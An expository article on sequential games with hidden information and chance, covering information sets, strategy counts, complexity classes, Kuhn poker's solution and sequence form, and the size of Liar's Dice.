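# The size and difficulty of sequential games with hidden information and chance

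## Game trees, chance draws, information sets and strategies

In a sequential game the players move in turn, and in many such games each player knows something the others do not, such as a hand of cards, the position of the ships in Battleship, or the most a bidder would pay at an auction. Game theorists usually model these games as trees and call them games in extensive form. Harold Kuhn gave the model its usual form in 1953, and it is still the standard, although Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021) propose a description that has no tree and leaves the order of play implicit.

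The size of a game in this form is often a poor guide to how much work it takes to find a good way of playing it. Some games with more strategies than anyone could list are easy to solve, while some with small trees are, as far as anyone knows, intractable. Explaining this requires a precise definition of size.

### A game with three cards

In *Games with Missing Information*, Strass (2024) presents a tiny version of poker that he credits to Binmore. Ann and Bob each put $1 into a pot and draw one card from a deck of three, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Ann looks at her card and either checks or raises by adding another dollar. If she checks, both players show their cards and the higher card takes the pot. If she raises, Bob can fold, which gives Ann the pot, or call by adding a dollar, and then the higher card wins.

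The tree of this game starts with the deal. The deal is a chance node, a point where the next move is drawn from a fixed probability distribution instead of chosen by a player. There are six ways to deal two of the three cards, each with probability 1/6. Ann has two moves after each deal, and Bob has two after each raise.

A history is a full record of the moves so far, including the chance moves, and each node of the tree is one history. (Poker papers often say "game state".) The histories at which play stops are terminal, and each has a payoff for every player. Here the payoff is the net gain in dollars. Ann gets 1 or −1 if she checks, 1 if she raises and Bob folds, and 2 or −2 if he calls. The game has 31 histories: the root, six deals after which Ann must move, six raises that Bob must answer, and eighteen endings.

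The deal (2, 1) gives Ann the 2 and Bob the 1. When Ann holds the 2, the deal may have been (2, 1) or (2, 3). These two histories form an information set, a set of histories that the player to move cannot tell apart. All the histories in an information set must offer the same actions, since otherwise the player could use the available actions to tell them apart. Ann has three information sets, one for each card she may hold. Bob also has three, one for each card he may hold when he faces a raise. Each of the six contains two histories.

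Each of Bob's information sets combines his private type, which is what chance revealed to him alone (the card), with the public history, which is the part of the record that every player has seen (the raise). Information sets have this structure in most card games.

Information sets are part of a game's rules, so changing them changes the game even if the tree stays the same. If the dealer shows Ann both cards, she has six information sets with one history in each. If instead Bob must answer a raise without looking at his card, he has a single information set containing six histories. The tree has 31 histories in every version. Farina (2024), in *Foundations of extensive-form games*, makes the same kind of change to Kuhn poker, a three-card game with slightly longer betting.

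A player whose information sets all contain a single history has perfect information. This is possible even in games with chance, such as backgammon, where both players see every dice roll. Hidden information can also arise without chance. At a penalty kick, the kicker and the goalkeeper choose at the same moment, and a tree can represent this by letting one of them move first and hiding that move from the other.

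### Private types as a chance draw

A hand of cards is drawn at random, but a rival firm's costs are not literally drawn, and for a long time it was unclear how game theory should deal with players who do not know each other's payoffs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, traced the difficulty to an infinite regress. What player 1 should do depends on what she believes about player 2's payoffs, what she believes player 2 believes about her own payoffs, what she believes player 2 believes about her beliefs, and so on. If each level is a probability distribution, the next level is a distribution over distributions, and a model built this way is very cumbersome.

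Harsanyi put everything private about a player into one object, the player's type, and let chance draw all the types at the start. In his example, two firms compete on price. One chance move sets firm 1's costs and financial resources, another sets firm 2's, and two more set how much each firm finds out about the other. Both firms know the joint probability distribution of the four draws, but each sees only the outcomes that concern itself. This removes the infinite regress of beliefs about beliefs, because a firm can work out its beliefs at every level by conditioning the joint distribution on its own type.

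This turns a game of incomplete information, whose players do not fully know the rules, into a game of complete but imperfect information, whose players know the rules but have not seen some earlier moves. A theory already existed for the second kind. Harsanyi also argued that any uncertainty about the rules can be modeled as uncertainty about payoffs. If firm 1 does not know whether firm 2 can use a certain strategy, for example, the model can give firm 2 the strategy in every case, with an extremely low payoff for firm 2 in the cases where it is supposed to be unavailable.

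The construction requires all the players' beliefs to come from one shared distribution, which Harsanyi called the basic probability distribution. Suppose two firms openly disagree about whether a third has low costs, one putting the chance at 90 percent and the other at 10 percent, and neither has private evidence to explain the gap. No single distribution yields both numbers. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968) calls a game consistent if a basic distribution exists and inconsistent if none does, and proves that in a consistent game the distribution is essentially unique. Card games meet the condition because the deck supplies the distribution, but for firms or bidders it is an assumption one can reasonably doubt.

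Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi a variant that still works when the condition fails. It treats every type of every player as a separate player, and a lottery then picks which of them take part. The number of players is then the total number of types, so Binmore's game would have six players, starting with Ann with the 1 and Ann with the 2. The drawback is that this adds many fictitious players, but the model is useful because the Ann who holds the 1 and the Ann who holds the 3 do have separate decisions to make.

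### Strategies

A pure strategy is a function that assigns one action to each of a player's information sets. It is defined on information sets rather than histories because a player cannot tell apart the histories in a set, so one action must serve them all. Ann moves at six histories with two actions at each, so there are 2⁶ = 64 functions from her histories to actions. Only eight of them give the same action at both histories of every information set. Ann cannot carry out the other 56, which include instructions such as "with the 2, raise if Bob has the 1 and check if he has the 3".

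The University of Amsterdam lecture slides *Game Theory 2024* (2024) give two equivalent definitions of a strategy. The first defines it on histories and requires it to treat indistinguishable histories the same way, and the second defines it on information sets. Harsanyi's strategies have the same form, since each is a function from a player's types to ordinary strategies. With k types, such a function is a list of k ordinary strategies, so the set of all such functions is the k-fold product of the ordinary strategy set with itself.

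The restriction can also rule out solving a game from the bottom of the tree up, one subtree at a time, as one can with perfect information. In Binmore's game, when Bob holds the 2 and Ann has raised, he should call if she has the 1 and fold if she has the 3, but he must do the same thing in both cases. Which is better depends on how often Ann raises with each card. So the right action at one node depends on what Ann does in a different part of the tree, under a deal that did not happen.

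Players can also randomise, which can be described in two ways. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Ann picks one of her eight plans at random before the game and sticks to it. A behaviour strategy gives a probability distribution over actions for each information set, so Ann randomises when she sees her card. Her mixed strategy takes seven independent numbers to specify (eight probabilities that sum to 1), and her behaviour strategy takes three.

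Whether a behaviour strategy can replace any mixed strategy depends on the player's memory. A player's sequence at a history is the list of the player's own information sets and actions on the way there. The player has perfect recall if all the histories in any one information set have the same sequence, which means the player never forgets what they saw or did. Strass gives a minimal example of imperfect recall, in which a player goes left or right, then has to move again without remembering which way they went. Kuhn proved in 1953 that with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy. People seldom forget their own last move, but team games such as bridge have imperfect recall when partners are treated as one player, because the second partner moves without knowing the first partner's cards.

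Much of the work on hidden-information games uses the maxmin value, the largest expected payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the opponents do. In symbols it is max over s₁ of min over s₂ of u₁(s₁, s₂), where s₁ is the player's own strategy, s₂ the opponents' and u₁ the player's expected payoff. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, point out that the minimum need only be taken over pure strategies, because the expected payoff is linear in the opponent's probabilities, so some pure reply is always among the worst for the player.

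In Binmore's game, Ann's pure maxmin value is 0, which she can secure by never raising or by raising only with the 3. Her other six pure strategies guarantee less. She can do better by randomising, always raising with the 3, always checking with the 2, and bluffing with the 1 a third of the time. When Bob holds the 2 and faces a raise, he then knows that Ann has the 3 three times out of four. If he calls, he wins $2 one time in four and loses $2 the other three, so he loses $1 on average, the same as if he folds. Ann's average gain over the six deals is 1/18 of a dollar, between five and six cents a hand. She cannot guarantee more, since Bob can hold her to 1/18 by calling with the 2 a third of the time, always calling with the 3 and always folding the 1.

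This game is zero-sum, so what one player wins the other loses. By the minimax theorem, in a two-player zero-sum game with mixed strategies, the most that one player can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold them. This equality need not hold with pure strategies. In this game, Ann can guarantee only 0 with a pure strategy, and Bob can hold her only to 1/6. The game's value with mixed strategies is 1/18, which lies between the two. Li and colleagues attribute much of the odd asymmetry in their results on pure strategies to this failure.

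In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs need not sum to zero. In price competition, for example, both firms can do badly at once. The maxmin value still exists, but it is based on an opponent who wants to hurt the player, and a rival firm may not want that. The usual aim is then a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, a pair of mixed strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when both are maxmin strategies.

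### Measures of size

People who say a game "has 10ⁿ states" may be counting any of several things. Five measures matter most, and a larger version of Binmore's game shows how differently they grow. This version has the same betting but uses 52 cards, numbered 1 to 52.

| Measure | 3 cards | 52 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Histories in the whole tree | 31 | 13,261 |
| Information sets, per player | 3 | 52 |
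| Actions summed over information sets, per player | 6 | 104 |
| Histories per information set | 2 | 51 |
| Pure strategies, per player | 8 | 2⁵² ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |

The number of histories determines how long it takes to go through the whole tree once. The number of actions, summed over information sets, is the number of probabilities needed to write down a behaviour strategy, so it determines how much memory a solution takes up. The number of histories per information set measures how much is hidden, since these are the possibilities a player has to weigh at a single decision.

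The number of pure strategies is the product of the numbers of actions over a player's information sets:

|S| = |A(I₁)| × |A(I₂)| × … × |A(Iₘ)|,

where I₁ to Iₘ are the information sets and A(I) is the set of actions at I. Because it is a product, it grows exponentially in the number of information sets. It even includes choices at information sets that the player's own earlier moves have made unreachable, although in Binmore's game this never happens, as each player moves at most once.

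One standard way to solve a small game is to write it as a table with a row for each of Ann's pure strategies and a column for each of Bob's. With three cards the table has 64 entries, but with 52 cards it has about 2 × 10³¹, too many for any computer to store. The table is a bad way to represent the 52-card game, because the tree has only 13,261 nodes and a behaviour strategy is a list of 52 probabilities. With perfect recall, algorithms can work on sequences of moves instead of whole strategies, which makes the 52-card game a small problem.

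### Complexity classes

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. For games, the usual test question is whether a player's maxmin value is at least some number m. The difficulty depends on how the game is written down. An explicit tree lists every node, so "polynomial time" means polynomial in the number of nodes. People describe chess and bridge by their rules instead. The rules are far shorter than the tree they generate, so the same amount of work is much larger relative to the length of the input.

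P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps for an input of length n. Li and colleagues credit Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel with the basic result for explicit trees, which is that linear programming finds maxmin behaviour strategies in polynomial time for two-player zero-sum games in which both players have perfect recall.

NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that can be checked in polynomial time, even if finding those proofs is difficult. One example is deciding whether Ann has a pure strategy that guarantees at least m, where the strategy itself is the proof. Checking it means computing Bob's best reply, which takes time linear in the size of the tree if he has perfect recall. coNP is the class of problems whose no-answers have such proofs.

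A reduction is a polynomial-time translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. If problem A reduces to problem B, a polynomial-time algorithm for B also gives one for A, so B is at least as hard as A. To show that a kind of game is hard, one therefore has to translate a known hard problem into the game. Translating the game into a hard problem does not show this, because easy problems also translate into hard ones.

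A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also lies in NP. The standard example is satisfiability, the question of whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. If any NP-hard problem had a polynomial-time algorithm, every problem in NP would too, and P would equal NP. P and NP are conjectured to be different.

Several larger complexity classes also arise in the study of games. Σ₂ᴾ contains problems of the form "is there an x such that for every y a polynomial-time check succeeds?" Games lead to such problems when the opponent's best reply is itself hard to find, for instance because the opponent is a team whose members hold different cards. Δ₂ᴾ lies between NP and Σ₂ᴾ. It contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question in one step. PSPACE contains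 the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

NEXP is the exponential-time version of NP, in which the proof of a yes-answer may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time. It arises naturally for games given by their rules, where even writing down a strategy can take exponential space. NEXPᴺᴾ is NEXP with an NP oracle, and it is the exponential-time version of Σ₂ᴾ. Each class in the chain P, NP, Δ₂ᴾ, Σ₂ᴾ, PSPACE, NEXP, NEXPᴺᴾ contains the one before it.

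PPAD is somewhat different from other complexity classes because its problems involve finding an object that certainly exists. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, so the problem is to find one. The defining PPAD problem concerns an enormous directed graph made up of separate paths and loops. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end of any path. Such an end must exist, but following the path to it may take exponentially many steps. Li and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Daskalakis and colleagues that computing a Nash equilibrium of a game in table form is complete for this class.

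### Three kinds of lower bound

A lower bound is a proof that a quantity cannot be smaller than a stated amount. In papers on games, that quantity may be a count, a running time or a number of plays.

A bound on a count follows from arithmetic and requires no unproved assumption. For example, the 52-card game has at least 4.5 × 10¹⁵ pure strategies per player. Such a bound has no direct bearing on difficulty, because an algorithm need not visit everything that was counted. The linear-programming method never lists the pure strategies. Even the number of histories sets a minimum running time only for algorithms that read the whole tree, and some algorithms skip large parts of it.

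A lower bound on running time applies to every possible algorithm, which makes it much stronger and harder to prove. Nearly all such results for explicit trees are NP-hardness results, so they depend on the assumption that P ≠ NP. Some results for games given by their rules need no such assumption, because NEXP is provably larger than P and a NEXP-hard problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm.

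Both sorts of hardness result concern the worst cases in families of games that grow without limit. They do not apply to a single game with a fixed deck, because that is one finite problem that a large enough computer can solve. They also do not automatically rule out fast approximate answers, since ruling those out takes a separate proof.

A bound on the number of plays applies to a player who must learn the game by playing it. Suppose Ann does not know the payoffs or the odds in the 52-card game. After 51 hands there is at least one card she has never held, and what she has learned about the others may not help her with that one. Payoffs are also noisy. If the average payoffs of two actions differ by a small amount ε, finding the better one takes on the order of 1/ε² trials, so halving ε quadruples the number of hands. A faster computer does not help, because Ann lacks data. The bound does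 not apply to a player who already knows the rules and the odds, since such a player can work out a strategy without playing.

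## Kuhn poker: three cards, counted by hand

In 1950, three years before he set out the tree model, Harold Kuhn published a poker game small enough to solve with pencil and paper. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, he attributed the difficulty of real poker to computation, since there are 2,598,960 possible five-card hands. He replaced the hands with single cards from a three-card deck and kept the betting, bluffing and hidden information. Game theorists now call this game Kuhn poker.

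Kuhn poker differs from Binmore's game by one rule. When Ann checks, the hand does not end, and Bob may bet. If he does, Ann must fold or call. Ann can therefore move twice in a hand, which introduces several ideas that the one-move game doesn't need.

### Rules and counts

Ann and Bob each put $1 into the pot and draw one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. (Kuhn numbered the cards 1, 2 and 3; Farina's version uses court cards.) The only bet allowed is $1. After the deal, there are five possible betting sequences.

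| Course of play | Result |
|---|---|
| Ann checks, Bob checks | Higher card wins $1 |
| Ann checks, Bob bets, Ann folds | Bob wins $1 |
| Ann checks, Bob bets, Ann calls | Higher card wins $2 |
| Ann bets, Bob folds | Ann wins $1 |
| Ann bets, Bob calls | Higher card wins $2 |

Each deal leads to four decision nodes: Ann's opening move, Bob's reply to a check, Bob's reply to a bet, and Ann's reply if she checked and Bob bet. There are also five endings, which makes nine nodes per deal. The six deals together have 54 nodes, of which 24 are decisions and 30 are endings, and the root brings the total to 55.

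As in Binmore's game, each information set contains two histories, one for each card the opponent may have. The 24 decision nodes therefore form 12 information sets, six per player. For each card she may hold, Ann has one information set at the opening and one after she has checked and Bob has bet. For each of his cards, Bob has one after Ann checks and one after she bets.

Each player has six information sets with two actions at each, which gives 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. Some of Ann's are duplicates, because a strategy that has her bet with the queen must also specify what she does with the queen after checking, which never happens. A reduced strategy leaves out choices at information sets that the player's own earlier moves rule out. Ann has three plans for each card (bet, check then fold, check then call), so she has 3³ = 27 reduced strategies.

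The same trick doesn't reduce Bob's 64 strategies. Ann's move decides which of his two information sets he reaches with a given card, so he needs a response for both. Von Stengel (1999), in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, calls information sets parallel when a player's own earlier moves do not separate them.

### Solving each deal with the cards face up

Ann moves at 12 histories, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 functions from her histories to actions, but only 64 of them are strategies. The other 4,032 depend on her opponent's card, which she can't see, and some of them would do very well if she could play them.

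With the cards face up, the player with the lower card never puts in another dollar and the player with the higher card never folds, so the higher card always wins $1. Ann has the higher card in three of the six deals, so her average winnings are $0 and the game looks fair.

To play this way, someone who holds the queen and faces a bet must call against the jack and fold against the king. The plan is not a strategy, because the player can't see which card the opponent holds. The game's true value to Ann is −1/18, so it is not fair.

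One way to try to repair the method is to solve each possible deal with open cards, average the results and choose the action with the best average. Game programmers call this perfect-information Monte Carlo search, and *Imperfect Information* (Sturtevant, 2011) covers its appeal and its faults. A player can at least make this choice without seeing the opponent's card. If Bob has the queen and faces a bet, calling wins $2 against the jack and loses $2 against the king, averaging 0, while folding always loses $1, so he always calls. He also never bluffs with the jack, because a bluff never works when the cards are open.

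Ann can exploit both habits by betting her king every time and never betting her jack. Sturtevant gives figures from a study he did with Jeffrey Long and others. Against an equilibrium opponent, the averaging player does as well as an equilibrium player would. Against an opponent who knows its habits and makes the best reply, it loses 0.083 a hand in Ann's seat and 0.166 in Bob's. An equilibrium player would lose 0.056 in Ann's seat and win 0.056 in Bob's. A player who acts at random loses 0.417 in Ann's seat and 0.5 in Bob's against a best reply.

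Sturtevant calls the underlying error strategy fusion. The calculation allows a separate choice in each of several situations that the player cannot tell apart. How much this matters depends on the game. The method can play very well in trick-taking games such as hearts, where every card played reveals something about the hidden hands. In Kuhn poker, no action reveals a card directly.

### Kuhn's solution

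Kuhn started with a table of 27 strategies for Ann against 64 for Bob, or 1,728 entries, and removed strategies that can never do better than some other one. Neither player should call a bet with the jack or fold the king. Ann gains nothing by opening with a bet on the queen. Bob would call only with the king, and she loses the same $2 to the king if she checks and then calls, while checking gives Bob a chance to bluff with the jack. For a similar reason, Bob should not bet the queen after a check. This leaves a table of eight rows and four columns. Kuhn then checked that the removed strategies could not appear in any optimal mixture.

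The solution has one free parameter, g, which is the probability that Ann opens with a bet when she has the king. It can be anything from 0 to 1. The entries below are the probabilities of betting or calling.

| Card | Ann opens with a bet | Ann calls after checking | Bob bets after a check | Bob calls a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | g/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Queen | 0 | 1/3 + g/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| King | g | 1 | 1 | 1 |

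The ratios come from making the other player indifferent. Ann bets with a king three times as often as with a jack, as in Binmore's game, so Bob does equally well by calling or folding with the queen. She calls with the queen at a rate that makes Bob do equally well by bluffing or checking with the jack.

Bob's column holds Ann to −1/18, which is easy to check by hand. With the jack she loses $1 on average whether she bets or checks. With the queen she loses 1/3 if she checks, whatever she does after that, and 1/2 if she bets. With the king she wins 7/6 either way. The average of her best results, −1, −1/3 and 7/6, is −1/18. Without randomising, Ann can guarantee only −1/6 and Bob can hold her only to +1/6, so the value again lies between these two amounts.

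Kuhn was struck that a game adapted from a real one, and not designed to have a tidy answer, has so many solutions, since almost all games have just one. At g = 0 Ann never opens with a bet. She checks every card, calls with the king and calls with the queen a third of the time, and this passive strategy is still optimal. There are even more solutions in mixed strategies. Ann has twelve basic optimal mixtures, which span a set with five dimensions, but written as behaviour strategies they all lie on the single line that g describes. Bob's two basic mixtures become one behaviour strategy. The extra dimensions are different ways of combining plans for the jack, the queen and the king, which make no difference to how Ann plays because she holds only one card in a hand.

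Bluffing in this game depends on the stakes. If the bet is at least twice the ante, the game has a solution in pure strategies without bluffing. Ann never opens with a bet, Bob bets only with the king, both call only with the king, and the value is 0. At the usual stakes, Ann's disadvantage comes entirely from Bob's right to bet after a check. In Binmore's game, where Bob lacks that right, she wins an average of 1/18 a hand, so the right lowers her average result by 1/9.

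### The sequence form

Kuhn's method depended on spotting useless strategies, and it does not extend to games with millions of strategies. Behaviour strategies are compact, with only six probabilities per player here, but they make the expected payoff nonlinear in a player's choices. The chance that Ann checks the queen and then calls, for example, is the product of two of her own probabilities, and the expected payoff contains such products. Von Stengel's *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* replaces each product with a single variable.

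In Kuhn poker, a player's sequences are the empty sequence ∅ and every possible list of the player's own moves with a given card. Ann has four for each card: check, bet, check then fold, and check then call. Including ∅, she has 13. Bob also has 13, because for each card he has two replies to a check and two to a bet. In any game, a player with perfect recall has one sequence for each action at each information set, plus the empty sequence.

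The realisation probability x of a sequence is the product of the player's own probabilities along it, leaving out the deal and the opponent. Ann's realisation probabilities cannot be negative, and they satisfy these equations for the queen:

x(∅) = 1

x(Q check) + x(Q bet) = x(∅)

x(Q check, fold) + x(Q check, call) = x(Q check)

The jack and the king each add two equations like the last two, which makes seven in total. Bob's probabilities, written y, also satisfy seven equations, one for the empty sequence and one for each of his information sets. Every way of playing gives probabilities that satisfy the equations, and any probabilities that satisfy them come from some way of playing. Bob's solutions form a six-dimensional cube whose 64 corners are his pure strategies. Ann's form a product of three triangles, one per card, whose 27 corners are her reduced strategies. The equations describe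 both shapes without listing their corners.

The payoffs go into a matrix A with a row for each of Ann's sequences and a column for each of Bob's. Whenever a pair of sequences leads to an ending, the entry is Ann's payoff there times the probability of the deal, 1/6. This is the part of the matrix for the deal in which Ann has the queen and Bob the jack:

| Ann, with the queen | Bob checks after a check | Bob bets after a check | Bob folds to a bet | Bob calls a bet |
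|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 1/6 | | | |
| Bet | | | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Check, fold | | −1/6 | | |
| Check, call | | 1/3 | | |

The full matrix is 13 by 13 and has six such blocks, one per deal. Each block has five entries, one for each ending, so 30 of the 169 cells contain a number. Ann's expected payoff is xᵀAy, the sum over all cells of the entry times the two realisation probabilities. It is linear in x for fixed y and in y for fixed x.

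This makes the game a linear program, a problem in which one maximises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. Suppose Ann has chosen x and Bob makes his best reply. When he has the queen and faces a bet, Ann's payoff from that information set, weighted by how often play gets there, is

(x(J bet) + x(K bet)) / 6 if he folds,

(2x(K bet) − 2x(J bet)) / 6 if he calls.

Bob picks the smaller of the two expressions. The program has a variable for this minimum, and one inequality for each expression keeps the variable at or below it. The two expressions are equal when x(K bet) = 3x(J bet), the three-to-one ratio in Kuhn's solution. Bob has six information sets, so there are six such variables, and Ann maximises their sum.

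In matrix notation, Ann's program is to maximise v₀ subject to

Ex = e, Fᵀv ≤ Aᵀx, x ≥ 0.

Here Ex = e stands for Ann's seven equations, F contains the coefficients of Bob's seven, and v has one entry for each of Bob's equations. The entry v₀, which belongs to his empty sequence, is the amount Ann can guarantee. The program has 20 unknowns, 7 equations and 13 inequalities, plus the requirement that x be non-negative.

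For example, in Kuhn's solution with g = 0, Ann never bets first, so the three information sets in which Bob faces a bet contribute 0 to her expected payoff. When he faces a check, his best replies contribute 1/3 with the jack, 0 with the queen and −7/18 with the king. The sum is −1/18.

Bob's problem is the dual of Ann's, so it has a variable for each of her constraints and a constraint for each of her variables. By linear programming duality, the two problems have the same optimal value, which proves the minimax theorem for these games. Solving either one also gives a proof that the solution is optimal.

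### Kuhn's theorem and perfect recall

By Kuhn's theorem, a player can replace a mixed strategy with a behaviour strategy that reaches each history with the same probability, whatever the other players do. Von Stengel's 1999 chapter derives the theorem from the sequence form in a few steps.

Take any mixed strategy. For each sequence, add up the probabilities of all the pure strategies that prescribe every move in it, and call the total x. Each pure strategy satisfies the linear equations, and so does any weighted average of them, so x satisfies them too. Now let h be an information set, σ the player's sequence on the way to h, and c an action at h. Define the behaviour strategy by

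probability of c at h = x(σc) / x(σ),

where σc is σ followed by c. If x(σ) is 0, the player never arrives at h, and any probabilities will do. This behaviour strategy has the same realisation probabilities as the mixed strategy. Chance and the opponents contribute the same factors in both cases, so every history is equally likely under the two.

Suppose Ann with the queen picks one of her three plans at random, each with probability 1/3. Then x(Q check) = 2/3 and x(Q check, call) = 1/3. The equivalent behaviour strategy is to check with probability 2/3 and, if Bob bets, to call with probability 1/2.

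Writing x(σ) in the proof requires perfect recall, because a single sequence σ must lead to h. Suppose Ann forgets her card by the time Bob bets. Her three later information sets merge into one, and three different sequences lead to it. She can still toss a coin before the deal to choose between two pure strategies. On heads she bets the jack, checks the king and calls if Bob bets. On tails she checks the jack, bets the king and folds if Bob bets. She always bets the queen. When she faces a bet, she has forgotten her card but can infer it from the coin, so she always calls with the king and folds with the jack.

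No behaviour strategy can do this. It would have to check each of the two cards half the time and then call with the same probability p for both, but matching her play requires p to be 1 with the king and 0 with the jack. The merged set also breaks the linear equations, because the probabilities of calling and folding there no longer add up to the probability of any one sequence. Three-player Kuhn poker has this kind of imperfect recall when two of the players are partners.

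### How the counts grow

A player with ℓ information sets and two actions at each has 2ℓ + 1 sequences and 2^ℓ pure strategies. The gap is small in Kuhn poker, where each player has 13 sequences and 64 pure strategies. With the same betting and a 52-card deck, each player has 209 sequences and 2^104 (about 2 × 10^31) pure strategies.

| Measure | 3 cards | 52 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Histories in the whole tree | 55 | 23,869 |
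| Information sets, per player | 6 | 104 |
| Pure strategies, per player | 64 | 2¹⁰⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³¹ |
| Reduced strategies, Ann | 27 | 3⁵² ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Sequences, per player | 13 | 209 |
| Entries in the sequence-form matrix | 30 | 13,260 |

Von Stengel's slides also credit Kuhn with a simplified poker that has 13 information sets and 8,192 pure strategies. This cannot be the three-card game, which has six information sets per player and 12 in total. Since 2¹³ = 8,192, the figures would fit a game in which one player has 13 information sets with two options each, but the slides do not give the rules of such a game. The 13 may be a slip, since each player in the three-card game has 13 sequences.

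Reduced strategies help in some games, but not enough. In von Stengel's example, the players have two moves at each turn and no part of the tree can be solved separately as a subgame. Each player then has about 2^√(n/2) reduced strategies in a tree with n nodes. A reduced strategy needs a plan for only one of the player's own moves at each turn, but for every opponent move that the player will later observe. The numbers of plans therefore add across the player's own moves and multiply across the opponent's. Only half the levels of the tree belong to the opponent, which is why the exponent grows with the square root of n. With 20,000 nodes, each player has about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, reduced strategies, while the number of sequences cannot exceed 20,000.

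These counts limit only methods that write out the whole strategy table. In 1972, before anyone in the West had used sequences for computation, Robert Wilson found a way to solve the table while storing only the strategies that the current mixture uses. In Kuhn poker, one of Ann's optimal mixtures uses just two of her 27 strategies.

Romanovskii published the linear program based on sequences in 1962, but English-speaking researchers overlooked it for decades. Reinhard Selten defined the same strategy spaces in 1988, but not as a way to compute solutions. In 1992 Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo gave the first polynomial-time method apart from Romanovskii's. They used sequences for one player and pure strategies for the other, so their program could have exponentially many inequalities. They generated only the ones they needed. In 1996 von Stengel used sequences for both players, in a program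 proportional in size to the tree.

Perfect recall and zero-sum payoffs make the polynomial-time result for explicit trees possible. With perfect recall, the players' options satisfy a short list of linear equations. Because the game is zero-sum, Bob's best reply is also Ann's worst case, so a single linear program can cover both players.

People often solve linear programs with the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the feasible region. Von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman (2002), in *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games*, note that the method can take exponentially many steps on specially built examples but usually works well. They used a related corner-to-corner method on games that need not be zero-sum, and solved typical trees of several hundred nodes in under a minute. They considered solving trees of this size hopeless with reduced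 strategies.

In November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which solves what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls one of the two big open problems in optimization. In earlier polynomial-time methods, the number of arithmetic steps could grow with the number of digits in the payoffs and chance probabilities. In the new algorithm, it is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the tree, however long the numbers are. This strengthens the guarantee for zero-sum games without changing which games it covers, and it makes no practical difference to Kuhn poker, where the payoff entries are all ±1/6 or ±1/3.

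The other result is less favourable to the simplex method. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) discusses the disproof of a conjecture that a short path of edges always connects any two corners of a polyhedron. On some polyhedra, the simplex method therefore needs more than polynomially many steps no matter how it chooses its path. The disproof does not show that the polyhedra that come from game trees are among them.

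The linear program still grows in proportion to the game tree, so the program for a full-sized poker game would be far too big to write down. Solvers for such games use iterative methods such as counterfactual regret minimisation, which keeps a few running totals at each information set and gradually improves the strategy.

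## Liar's Dice: private types multiplied by public bids

Kuhn poker has 12 information sets because a player can hold any of 3 cards at any of 4 points in the betting. The same multiplication gives the number of information sets in every game where chance deals the private types at the start and all players see every later move. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, two players with one die each have only six types per player, but the bidding can go thousands of ways, and the number of pure strategies has thousands of digits.

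### The product rule

Suppose that each of n players gets one of T types, that everyone sees every move after the deal, and that the public history alone determines whose turn it is and which actions are legal. Let D be the number of public decision points, which are the public histories at which someone must move. Every combination of types can occur at every public decision point, because the types do not affect which public histories are possible.

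The player to move knows only their own type and the public history, so there are T × D information sets in total. A history also fixes the other players' types. If the types are independent, there are Tⁿ combinations of them and Tⁿ × D decision histories. Each information set therefore contains Tⁿ⁻¹ histories, one for each combination of types that the other players may have.

Independence also makes inference simpler. Ann learns nothing about Bob's type from her own, so at a given public decision point her beliefs about his type depend only on the public history and his strategy.

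### One die each

Each player rolls a die under a cup and looks at it. The players then take turns bidding. A bid claims that at least a certain number of all the dice show a certain face, such as two fives. The next player either makes a higher bid or calls the bidder a liar. After a call, both players show their dice, and the bidder wins 1 from the caller if the claim is true and loses 1 if it is false. In many versions the highest face is wild and counts as any other, which changes the payoffs but not the size of the game.

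Under the rules in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), a bid is higher if it has more dice, or the same number of dice and a higher face. With two dice in play, this ranks the 12 possible bids from one 1 to two 6s. Each bid must be higher than the last, so any set of bids can occur, but in only one order. The public history before the call is therefore a subset of the 12 bids, and there are 2¹² = 4,096 such subsets, including the empty one at the start of the game. A player must move at each of these histories, so D = 4,096.

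The game therefore has 6 × 4,096 = 24,576 information sets and 36 × 4,096 = 147,456 decision histories. A call can follow any non-empty set of bids, which gives 36 × 4,095 = 147,420 endings. With f-sided dice, there are 2f bids and f × 4ᶠ information sets. This formula matches the counts for all three die sizes in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026).

| Measure | 4 faces | 5 faces | 6 faces |
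|---|---|---|---|
| Possible bids | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Public decision points | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Information sets, both players | 1,024 | 5,120 | 24,576 |
| Histories per information set | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Decision histories | 4,096 | 25,600 | 147,456 |
| Endings | 4,080 | 25,575 | 147,420 |

Published totals can differ slightly, depending on how the deal and the last bid are treated. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) lists 294,883 histories for the six-sided game, 7 more than the decisions and endings together. The extra 7 are chance nodes, one for the first player's roll and one for the second player's roll after each of the six possible first rolls.

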